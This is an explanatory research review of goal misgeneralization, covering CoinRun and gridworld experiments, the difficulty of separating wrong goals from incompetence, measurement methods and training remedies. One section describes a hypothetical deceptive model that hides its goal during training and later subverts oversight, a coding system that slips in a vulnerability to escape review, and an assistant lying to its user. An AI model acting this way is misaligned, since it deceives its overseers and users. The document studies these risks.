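The agent also observed its rewards as it went along, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, but it kept following anyway. Presumably it had little reason to learn that a run of penalties means it should stop following, because its guide had always been right in training.

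### Why InstructGPT is only a possible example

OpenAI used people's ratings to train its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model will still explain the best ways to rob a grocery store. At first this looks like a clear case of goal misgeneralization in a model that people use, since InstructGPT is competently doing something its trainers apparently didn't want.

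But the labelers, the people who rated InstructGPT's answers during training, were told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two qualities. They might have given a detailed answer about robbery a high rating. If so, the feedback was faulty, and the failure is specification gaming. Shah and colleagues asked the researchers behind InstructGPT, who guessed that some labelers would have rated such answers high and others low.

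*More examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred this, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise, it is specification gaming. But if the guess about the labelers is right, they might have disagreed about this too.

CoinRun doesn't have this problem because its reward is a computer program, which anyone can run on a level with the coin moved to see what it rewards. With human raters, someone has to guess what they would have said about answers they never saw. According to the post, this will probably become harder as systems grow more complicated, and so will telling the two kinds of failure apart. Ngo and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT and call it a speculative example.

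### Built to fail, or found by chance

It would be useful to know how often goal misgeneralization happens when nobody is trying to produce it. The team's account of how they got their examples, which they gave from memory, helps a little:

| Example | Origin | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Built to fail | A good deal of adjustment. Some agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Others never learned to plan a route, perhaps because apples and shields were too densely packed. |
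| Tree Gridworld | Built to fail | The first version had shields too, and the team found no training algorithm that could learn to play it. A simpler version without shields worked after some adjustment. |
| Gopher's questions | Built to fail | The idea worked immediately. |
| Following the anti-expert | Found by chance | No coaxing |
| InstructGPT's harmful answers | Found by chance, and may not be an example | No coaxing |

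The team also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish. So the examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen in quite different kinds of learning system, but they don't show how often it does. Even the examples found by chance don't show this, because nobody knows how many other systems would have passed a similar test. Shah and colleagues keep a public list of examples and invite people to add to it, but people submit failures, not systems that generalized as intended. The team asked for follow-up work on how likely the problem is in practice.

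The difficulty of producing goal misgeneralization in the gridworlds isn't strong evidence that it is rare. Most of the difficulty was in getting the agents to play competently, and an incompetent agent can't show goal misgeneralization. Gopher, by contrast, could already ask questions and add numbers. But the experiment with summaries also used a capable language model, and it didn't produce goal misgeneralization.

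Goal misgeneralization may not have a single rate of occurrence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels led to the wrong goal when that share was small enough. The rate of failure would then depend on how often training includes situations where the two goals conflict, which differs between systems.

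In a 2023 review, Hadshar judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak, and weaker than the evidence for specification gaming. All the examples she found were demonstrations, not failures of systems in use, and some involved very crude differences between training and test. She found no case of real-world harm. She also stressed that the examples show only how the systems behaved. She quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, called "goal misgeneralization" something of a shorthand, because "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and the system might just be following a wrong heuristic.

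### An intended model and a deceptive one

Needless questions and surplus shields do little harm. Shah and colleagues think the problem matters more for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They compare two AGI systems that the same training might produce:

- The **intended model** does what its designers want.
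- The **deceptive model** has some other goal, but it is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it if it acts against their intentions.

The deceptive model therefore behaves as well in training as the intended model does. Both get the same score, so the score can't determine which of them training produces, even if the designers reward only the behavior they intended. A deceptive model would later try to subvert human oversight to carry out its own plans.

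This case also fits the framework of two parameter settings, but the two models behave alike for a different reason. In CoinRun, the two goals called for the same actions until researchers moved the coin. The deceptive model's goal may call for quite different actions from the start, but the model avoids them because it predicts a penalty, and it can do this in any test it recognizes as a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a finite set of behavioral tests can't single out an aligned model if models can detect signs of being evaluated.

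An intelligent system can understand what its designers meant and still pursue a different goal. The deceptive model does this, and it uses that understanding to work out what to hide. Ngo and colleagues add that the training algorithm, not the model, selects the model's goals. It favors goals that produce high scores and that the network learns easily, whether or not anyone would want them.

Shah and colleagues introduce the deceptive model "by assumption", so their comparison shows only that training could produce one. The step from a gridworld agent to such a model requires much the same assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues listed for deceptive alignment in 2019: a long-term goal, knowledge of being in training, and an eventual end to the threat of modification. Ngo and colleagues discuss these assumptions in more detail.

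They argue that training on short tasks could produce a long-term goal, because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. They suggest that a model might extend a goal to longer periods than it was trained on, much as InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They also suggest that the wrong goal could be acquiring resources. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing this behavior until the model pursues it for its own sake.

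A model that knows it is in training would have a second reason to behave well, besides protecting its goal from change. High scores make people more likely to trust and deploy the model.

Finally, the model has to notice when it no longer needs to behave well. As early evidence that this is possible, Ngo and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could tell perfectly whether news articles might have been in its original training text, partly because it knew when that text ended. They acknowledge that recognizing such articles is not the same as telling training from deployment.

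None of the gridworld agents did any of this. The shield collector behaved well in its 25 steps because shields were useful, not because it was waiting for the monsters to leave. The 2022 experiments support the claim that a system can score well in training and still have the wrong goal. They don't test whether a system would form long-term goals or hide them, so that part of the argument needs other evidence.

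Even if all the assumptions hold, equal scores don't make the two models equally likely. Hadshar quotes an interview in which Jacob Hilton, who had criticized the analysis of the CoinRun network, said he was fairly persuaded that misgeneralization would continue as systems reason more abstractly. He was much less confident that it would look like the usual stories about AI seeking power.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gave a somewhat different account, in which deception requires specification gaming as well as goal misgeneralization and greater capability. Its example is a system that writes code and earns reward when programmers accept its changes. The system learns the goal of getting changes accepted rather than writing good code. Once its developers trust it and check it less, it slips in a vulnerability that will let it add code without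 review.

The reward in this scenario is imperfect because programmers sometimes accept changes with subtle faults. The deceptive model can exploit these errors to score higher than the intended model, so training may favor it. With a perfect reward, the two models would score equally.

The paper describes specification gaming as very common and says more capable models are very likely to plan. Its least certain claim is that goal misgeneralization will lead to undesirable long-term goals, which it rates as anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible", depending on the model's inductive bias and on how people use it. When the paper came out, its researchers knew of several examples of goal misgeneralization, but none that had produced a long-term goal.

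## Whether the two failures can be told apart

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 are evidence of goal misgeneralization only if someone can tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Koch and Langosco, two of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment, acknowledged in June 2021 that even their own result could be described as the agent never having learned the skill of pursuing a coin. They found it more natural to say that the agent had learned to get through levels and was heading for the wrong place. But they also gave an argument that the definitions then in use did not distinguish between the two failures.

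The argument starts from Hubinger's definition of the behavioral objective as the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behavior. It has four steps:

1. Suppose the method assumes that whatever a system does is the best way to get what it wants. The goal it recovers is then just the behavior in another form. If a CoinRun agent gets stuck against a box, its goal is to be stuck against that box.
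2. Every system therefore pursues its behavioral objective perfectly, in new situations as well as old ones, and capability robustness can never fail.
3. Suppose we measure capability against the base objective instead. An agent that can't reach the coin now counts as incompetent, as it should. But its behavior also fits some goal other than reaching the coin, so its objective robustness has failed too.
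4. Either way, every failure is a failure of objective robustness.

The method could allow for mistakes, so that the stuck agent could count as wanting the coin but playing badly. But then someone has to distinguish mistakes from odd preferences, and Koch and Langosco thought it very unclear how. The method could instead infer the goal from a limited set of observations, such as the training levels, but in CoinRun those levels wouldn't determine which goal to infer. Anyone who knew what a system would do in every possible situation wouldn't need to ask about its goal, because they would already know whether it was safe.

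### One action, several explanations

Mistakes are hard to separate from preferences in general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn from their behavior, but its mathematics applies to any policy.

They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner may be excellent, biased or hopeless. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

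For a small example, imagine an agent at a fork, with a coin to the left and a bare wall to the right. It goes right. All of these explain why:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand wall | Competently |
| To reach the coin | Badly, because it confuses left and right |
| Nothing (every action has a reward of 0) | It goes right whatever the rewards are |
| To go right at this fork (reward 1, otherwise 0) | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
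| Not to go right at this fork (reward −1, otherwise 0) | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The first row describes goal misgeneralization, and the second describes a capability failure. The last three rows apply Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions, which work for any policy.

Further tests can rule out particular rows. If the agent also goes right when the coin is on the right, it isn't simply confusing the two directions. But it might want the coin and always expect it to be on the right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so more observation can't remove the ambiguity.

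The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, and given the policy, each of the last three rows needs only a few more lines of code. So these strange explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer, because it also has to specify the agent's particular biases.

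Yet people constantly judge whether someone failed because they lacked skill or because they didn't really want to succeed, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Anyone who wants to separate a trained system's goal from its competence also needs normative assumptions.

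### Goals inside the system, or only its generalization

Hubinger looks for the goal inside the system. He and his coauthors thought it makes sense to say a model has an objective if it searches for actions using one represented inside it, but that it might not make sense to say this of learned models in general. Koch and Langosco call this the objective-focused approach. It doesn't require inferring a mesa-objective from behavior, so the collapse argument doesn't apply to it.

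In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski proposes defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, which has the same advantage. Capability robustness is not quite the right condition to pair with this definition, so he provisionally replaces it with "inner robustness", which concerns the system's strategies for achieving its mesa-objective. But all of this applies only to systems that have a mesa-objective, and helps only if someone can find it. Koch and Langosco add that a powerful system might run on a complicated mixture of rules of thumb, in which case reasoning about its goal would be little help in predicting its behavior.

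Rohin Shah prefers what Koch and Langosco call the generalization-focused approach, which doesn't need a definition of the system's goal. It divides alignment into getting the behavior people want on the training distribution and ensuring that the system never behaves catastrophically on any input. Koch and Langosco thought this suited the practical task better, since developers can check only how a model performs in training. The rewards that the reward function would assign in other situations have no influence on the network that training produces.

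Shah expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, without a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness, so he preferred to separate them less than Hubinger did. Koch and Langosco ended up with a spectrum that runs from systems that do nothing sensible to systems that competently do the wrong thing. They kept the two names because they cared most about the second kind of failure, even though they couldn't say exactly where it begins.

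A reader of Hubinger's definitions pointed out another way that goals and abilities are hard to separate. A weak robot whose goal is to beat someone at chess may be harmless because it can only look for good moves, but a stronger robot with the same goal might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger judges a goal by what an agent pursuing it perfectly would do, so even the weak robot's goal counts as bad. To apply that standard, someone has to work out what a perfect player would do.

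Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, found the definitions confusing because they lacked mathematics. She couldn't tell what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning was, or how well an agent must do out of distribution to count as performing "well". No agent can do very well in every possible new situation, so the definition must restrict which situations count.

Kosoy's example was an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Hubinger's implications entail that someone with good intentions and robust capabilities would not do this, so the researcher must lack capability robustness, but she didn't know in what sense. She suggested making the concepts precise in at least one very simple model.

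A comment on *refactoring alignment attempt 2*, a forum post about dividing up the alignment problem, makes a more practical complaint about Hubinger's scheme. In a good division, each subproblem would involve only a few components of the system, such as the training data, the training objective or the network's architecture, and ideally just one. Capability and objective robustness do poorly by this standard, at least in CoinRun, where the same network learned from the same levels both how to jump and where to go.

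### Clear cases and a disputed one

Some systems keep the goal and the planner separate. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, someone asked for a capability failure that wasn't also an objective failure, and a commenter suggested robots that plan by searching. Engineers write the reward function by hand, and a program then searches for movements that score well. In an unfamiliar environment the search may be too hard, so the robot scores badly on its own reward function. We know its goal hasn't changed, because it is written in the program. An observer who assumed the robot had planned perfectly would wrongly infer a different reward function.

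Most trained networks have no written goal to check. The same commenter replied that people can still get evidence about a model beyond its behavior by running experiments. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little more) or change its prompt, and see whether the failure disappears. Shah and colleagues included this idea in their 2022 definition of capability.

Adversarial examples are harder to assign to one type of failure. Another commenter had offered the case of a classifier that mislabels an altered picture of a panda as a pure capability failure. A classifier isn't a mesa-optimizer, so on this view there is no inner goal to be at fault. The person who had asked the question wondered why it wasn't an objective failure, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. The commenter who had mentioned robots replied that the network's training minimized a measure of error, and that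 relying on fragile details in the pictures does reduce that error on the training data. On this account the fault lies in the training objective, which makes the case more like specification gaming.

There is good evidence that such details are informative. In one experiment, researchers trained and tested image classifiers on photographs filtered so heavily that people see only gray. The classifiers still picked the right category out of 1,000 about half the time. A network that uses details like these has learned a proxy that works well on ordinary pictures, much as "go right" worked in training. An attacker who changes those details is doing something like moving the coin, but the network looks broken to anyone who sees it mislabel a panda.

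Langosco and colleagues concede that the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, and they mention adversarial examples in this context. They argue that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, in which capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what earns reward. The failures are also easier to tell apart in reinforcement learning because an agent takes many actions in a row. An observer can watch it avoid a pit and climb a box before it misses the coin, whereas a classifier gives only a label.

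In a 2023 review, Hadshar questioned whether real cases can be clearly sorted into capability failures and objective failures, since a tumor detector that has learned to look for rulers will just seem incompetent to anyone who tests it.

### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues offered the kind of simple mathematical model that Kosoy had asked for. They took it from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which gives a way to calculate, from a system's movements alone, the probability that it is pursuing a goal.

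The calculation compares two kinds of description. A device is a table of responses, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with occasional errors. Nobody knows in advance which table or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the tables, weighted by how plausible each is beforehand, and do the same for the goals. The two averages are the device mixture and the agent mixture. Each gives the observed path a probability, p_dev or p_agt. If we start with even odds, the probability that we are watching an agent is

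p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. It can face 24 different circumstances, with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible tables. An agent has one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation classified it as an agent, even when it took 66 steps over a route that needed 36. The calculation classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that a triangle following the walls wanted to avoid them.

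In the definition that Langosco and colleagues built on this, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. They tested the definition on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. These paths came from scripts that imitated different kinds of policy, not from trained networks. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a smaller number means that the description predicted the path better:

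| Scripted path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest route to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random steps, unless the path happens to cross a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy: shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

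In the third row, the two values differ by 3, so the path is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. The probability of an agent is then 1 / (1 + 20.1), or about 0.047. The reported 0.0674 requires a difference of about 2.6, which is possible because 72 and 69 are rounded. In the second row, the difference is 15.9, so the path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture. The test therefore separates the two failures by a wide margin when the paths are this clear.

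Neither description fit the capability failure well. Random steps follow neither a goal nor a table of responses, and the device mixture predicted them only slightly better than the agent mixture did. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result with 100 random steps. Their values were 144.11 for the agent mixture and 141.64 for the device mixture, with a probability of 0.08 that the steps came from an agent.

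This definition might exclude CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization. "Keep right, and jump when something is in the way" is a reaction to immediate surroundings, like following a wall. The example would not count if a table of responses predicted the agent's path better than any goal.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the test works because it assumes a planner, under which an agent takes a best action most of the time and its errors are random. A system with a systematic bias could therefore look like a device, or like an agent with some other goal. The result also depends on which devices the test allows. The devices in this test couldn't see their own position, and one that could might store a route to any square.

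Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer assumes. They also point out a problem with allowing every possible program as a device. Some of those programs can interpret descriptions of agents, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches.

Langosco and colleagues note that it is generally hard to say beforehand how plausible each goal is, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large and complex environments. The grid was a simpler case because the possible goals were just its squares. Langosco and colleagues also note that the division into agents and devices doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents.

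### Measuring skill first

Another approach is to test a system's skills separately before examining what it does with them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) did this with language models, which can take instructions for each part of a task. It defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

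In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The researchers first gave the model a single block and asked only for its height. From the errors it made, they simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. They then calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

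Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters on average, full use of the model's skills would give 17, and the model's towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

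This avoids the collapse argument, because the researchers measure capability on separate tasks instead of inferring it from the failure they want to explain. But a low score shows only that a model isn't making full use of its skills for the goal it has been given. The model might be pursuing another goal, or none. The method also requires tasks that divide into independent parts, and a list of the skills that matter.

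In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide errors differently, by whether a model makes the same error each time. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and split its total error into bias² and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance, because the average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues take bias as a sign that a model is consistently pursuing the wrong objective. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

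Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced systems working on complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

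However, consistency is an unreliable sign of a goal. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has high bias but isn't pursuing anything. An agent with a fixed wrong goal can also produce varied results. For example, the CoinRun agent that always heads right might hit the coin by accident on one attempt at a level and miss it on the next. The measurements are therefore better evidence of how predictable failures are than of whether a goal causes them.

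One of their experiments is closer to the original distinction. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long, coherent sequence of steps. But the program had only one objective, so the training didn't include a proxy that the networks could learn instead, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

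### Reading goals from the network

Examining a system's internal workings might show what it is pursuing when its behavior can't settle the question. Mini and colleagues' 2023 study of the maze-solving mouse was an early attempt at this, but it located only the intended goal, the cheese, in the network.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine both kinds of evidence. Like Everitt and colleagues, they start from the problem that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability rather than the lack of a goal. They tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, could navigate to a goal square on a grid shown to it in full as text. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

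They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to map what was in each square of the grid from the language model's internal activity. The map was about 70 to 75 percent accurate. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it showed walls only vaguely. Arghal and colleagues used the map to check whether each wrong move would have been right if the grid had looked the way the model apparently represented it. On average, 57.9 percent would have been. These moves look like mistakes about the grid, made by a system that was still trying to reach the goal.

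That figure probably overstates the case. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map, with about 87 percent correct against 82.5 percent. If the map showed exactly what the model was acting on, the moves should fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information when it has to choose a single position for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised agreement with the decoded map above agreement with the true grid, but it also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

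A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, its choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. They leave the causal link between the decoded map and the model's behavior an open question.

Arghal and colleagues found their clearest sign of a competing goal in the model's behavior. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75 percent of them were toward the key. The model could do the task, so lack of skill doesn't explain the detours well. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

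In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behavior nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It might want the cheese now or be willing to eat it later. Each version predicts different behavior in some situation, and there is always a more detailed version to test.

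Another objection concerns competing mice. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, a second mouse has to work out what the first believes about the second, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The problem is again to distinguish strategy from incompetence, but here an agent may have a reason to look incompetent.

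Researchers who look inside a system for goals still need a definition of a goal. To train a probe that detects goals, they must first choose examples of systems that have them, and the probe may not generalize beyond those examples. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

A goal that fits an agent's behavior well can still be useful. "Go right" predicted what the CoinRun agent did when "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" did not. But each test required someone to think of the rival goal first and build a level where it would lead to different behavior.

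## Which goal a system learns, and how training can change it

Designers can test which of two goals an agent has learned by putting it in levels where the goals conflict, but only after training. They would also like to predict which goal training will produce, and to know how to get the one they want.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, since otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and fails when the situation changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent can still learn the intended objective when both conditions hold. Langosco and colleagues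 conclude that which objective it learns depends mostly on the inductive bias of the network and its training algorithm.

Langosco and colleagues' paper gives two reasons to expect a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. First, the proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that the network picks up more readily. In CoinRun, for example, "right" is the same direction in every picture, while the coin is a few pixels that the network has to find. Second, the proxy may be denser, meaning that it gives the learner feedback more often. The paper notes that agents with little experience often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

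Like Hubinger and colleagues, they draw an analogy with human evolution. The analogy is loose because natural selection acts on genes over many generations, while a training algorithm directly adjusts the network that chooses the actions.

### When two goals earn the same reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents the problem as a short proof. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also performs perfectly on the first goal throughout training, so a training method that accepts any agent with perfect training performance on the first goal may return this one. In the other situation, the agent will competently pursue the second goal and do very badly by the first.

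The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agents are perfect and that the two goals agree completely in training. It also assumes that training does not favor any one of the agents that do equally well, or at least that developers cannot know which one they will get. Real training methods have inductive biases that favor some agents over others, so the result shows only that goal misgeneralization may happen, not how likely it is.

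The paper applies the result to an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels and makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" then fit the training data equally well, but they differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, the second goal earns more reward. The feedback itself is then wrong, so the failure is closer to specification gaming.

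Training can produce a policy that follows a proxy even when the proxy sometimes conflicts with the intended goal during training. In the keys-and-chests experiment, for example, the proxy was imperfect even in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for such cases by assuming that training stops at some policy close to the best one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1 percent of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then scores at most 0.01 below the best on average, so training may stop at that policy if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score. If the goals later conflict in 90 percent of levels, and following the proxy lowers the score by more than 0.8 in each of those, the same policy's average score will be more than 0.72 below the best.

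### Predicting preferences from training history

These proofs don't show which goal an actual network will learn. Brown and Young tried to predict this from the order of an agent's training, using the small mazes described at the start.

Brown and Young began with 12 objects, in three colors and four shapes, and trained one agent to reach each. Every agent got 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They then trained copies of each agent again, each on one of eight red or black objects. For the tests, they added a new color and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair of objects, and they recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

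The scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent picks one over the other. They could easily have failed to predict the agents' choices, because no set of scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. They predicted 89.73 percent of the held-back choices, excluding pairs where the agent's choices were close to even. That figure covers 298 agents, including the original 108. Some of the other agents trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

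The strength of the preference for shape over color depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Early goals also persisted after later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond, and then a red cross, still strongly preferred diamonds and blue things. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second round strengthened that feature and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

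### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a model that has ten hidden numbers. These numbers determine how much the agent values each color and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. The method simulates training on this small model. Each simulated step changes the ten numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to go to the training object, and the changes stop once that object is valuable enough.

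Some features gain value faster than others. In an invented example, all values start at 0 and training stops when the object's value reaches 1.5, while "red" and "diamond" gain value at the same rate and "cross" gains it twice as fast.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

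In the second row, the first round gives 0.75 each to "red" and "diamond", so the red cross is already worth 0.75 when the second round starts. The second round only has to add another 0.75, and two thirds of that goes to "cross". The agent therefore ends up valuing crosses half as much as if it had never seen the diamond, even though its last round of training was the same. Reversing the order of the rounds changes the result, as it often did with the real agents when the two objects shared a feature.

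In the full method, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the method's 57 adjustable settings once for all 298 agents. The fitted speeds were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which matches the difference between the agents trained on the red cross and the red diamond.

The method predicted the preferred object in 79 percent of pairs, excluding cases where the agent reached neither object and, again, near-even pairs. The scores did better, at almost 90 percent, but they were based on each agent's own choices, while the method uses only the agent's training history. A version of the method that considered only the last round of training got 72 percent, so the earlier round matters too. A version that ignored the order of the rounds got 78.6 percent, so the order matters much less than one might infer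 from the table.

The method also worked on training histories that Brown and Young had left out of the fitting, with an average error only about 1 percent higher. When they fitted it to agents with one round of training and applied it to agents with two, its error was about half that of a baseline that treated every outcome as equally likely.

All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, and each training history was run with only one random seed. The preference for shape may be specific to this type of network, and the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze mostly went by color. The method also needs a list of the features that might matter. Such a list is easy to write for colored shapes in a maze, but nobody has one for a language model. Language models also go through several rounds of training.

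### Adding variety, and knowing what to vary

Ngo and colleagues warn that the usual ways of improving generalization may only make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal, so a remedy has to change what the agent pursues as well as how skillfully it acts. The simplest remedy is to include situations in training where the proxy fails. In CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place in a few training levels helped a lot.

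The number of such situations an agent needs varies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured this in three small grid games, two of them versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests. In the third, the cheese sat on a dish in most training levels but was away from it in the test. When training levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, having the cheese and dish apart in about 1 percent of them was enough for the agent to learn to go to the cheese instead of the dish. The other two games needed about 10 percent of levels to reveal the intended goal.

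Knowing what to vary in training is harder. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It might have learned the goal of booking restaurants rather than arranging what Alice prefers. Once the pandemic begins, it keeps suggesting restaurants even though it knows she would rather have a video call, and it may lie to her about the risk of infection to persuade her. More data from the same years wouldn't have helped, because none of it would have included a pandemic. Shah and colleagues point out that many other things stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war, and designers can't list them all.

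### Choosing levels by regret

If designers can generate a wide range of levels, they can leave it to an algorithm to find the revealing ones. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the agent's regret:

regret on a level = best possible score on that level − the agent's score

An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary's objective favors levels with the cheese away from the corner, without anyone having to specify that corners are the problem.

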